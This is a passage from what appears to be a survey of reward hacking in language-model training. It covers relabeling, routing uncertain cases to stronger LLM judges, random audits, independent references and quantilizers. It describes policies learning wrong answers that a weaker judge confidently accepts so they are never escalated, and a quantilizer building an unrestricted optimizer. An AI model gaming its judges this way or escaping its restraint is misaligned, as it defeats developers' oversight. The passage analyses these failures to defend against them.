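New labels can correct a trend that the reward model has extended too far. Raters who slightly prefer longer summaries may reject one padded with a thousand extra characters, and the reward model could learn from their labels where the preference stops. But if raters still prefer a confident wrong answer when they see it, relabeling makes U a better estimate of the wrong T. Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the gold model that supplied the labels also defined the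 true value.

### Which answers to check

Labels from careful judges are expensive, so developers may want to save them for uncertain cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does this during training by sending those cases to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For the same number of calls to the judge, this worked better than sending random cases. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain cases to people as well, which would add the policy's new responses to the preference data.

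The savings depend on the cheaper judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast models that return a verdict directly and passed their less confident verdicts to Claude Opus, a stronger and more expensive model. The table shows results for two strong fast judges on two benchmarks:

| Fast judge | Benchmark | Share sent to Opus | Combined accuracy | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
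| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

On LLMBar, these combinations cost 15% and 21% as much as using Opus for everything. Kev-4B, a weaker fast judge, had to hand off 80% of the LLMBar items to come within one point of Opus. On JudgeBench, it handed off 67% and still scored five points below Opus.

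These are fixed sets of questions. During training, a policy can learn to write wrong answers that the weaker judge accepts with confidence, so they are never passed to the stronger judge. Checking a random sample of accepted answers as well would close this gap, because the selection doesn't depend on the weaker judge's confidence. If 5% of accepted answers use an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of them. If only one in a thousand does, the sample needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including one. The person or model doing the checking still has to recognize the exploit.

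### Independent measures of quality

A second measure helps most when it fails on different answers from the first. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand fools a checker and one in a thousand fools a judge. If these failures are independent, only one in a million fools both, but the judge adds no protection if the same answers fool both.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplements checkers with a learned reward model or a language model that judges whether the response does what the user intended. Either one takes extra memory and computing time throughout training.

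Independent measures can also show how large the shared errors are. Measuring a panel against a single noisy reference exaggerates the panel's error, so Afrin and Shihab use two references with independent errors. If e is the panel's error and the references have errors a and b, the measured errors are e − a and e − b. When e, a and b are all independent, the covariance of the two measured errors equals the variance of e. For example, if all three errors have a variance of 1, the error measured against a single reference has a variance of 2, while the covariance gives the correct value of 1.

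References with independent errors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab recommend using different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models, but many open-ended tasks have no exact checker. If both references share the panel's preference for confident answers, their measurements will not show it.

### Limiting the search itself

Mild optimization means looking for a good option without trying to get the highest possible score. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known proposal. The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, motivates it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

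A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do. It ranks those actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution. This can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so if harm is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution)/q.

If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1% causes a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 actions on average. This limit holds even if the catastrophic actions have the highest scores, and it requires no estimate of uncertainty. Best-of-n has a similar limit, because picking the best of n ordinary actions makes a catastrophe at most n times as likely as taking one at random.

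The limit applies to excellent actions too. If one action in a million is excellent, the same quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The limit also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 10% at every step, a ten-step plan can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans.

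Someone also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studied quantilizers when the observed reward may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a stricter cutoff may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system suddenly fails. So developers under pressure to improve results would have a reason to keep tightening the cutoff by lowering q, much as they might switch off an inconvenient penalty.

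*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its restraint when it modifies itself or builds another system. Building an unrestricted optimizer might score highly. If such actions are rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer's bound limits how often it takes them, but not what the new system does afterward.
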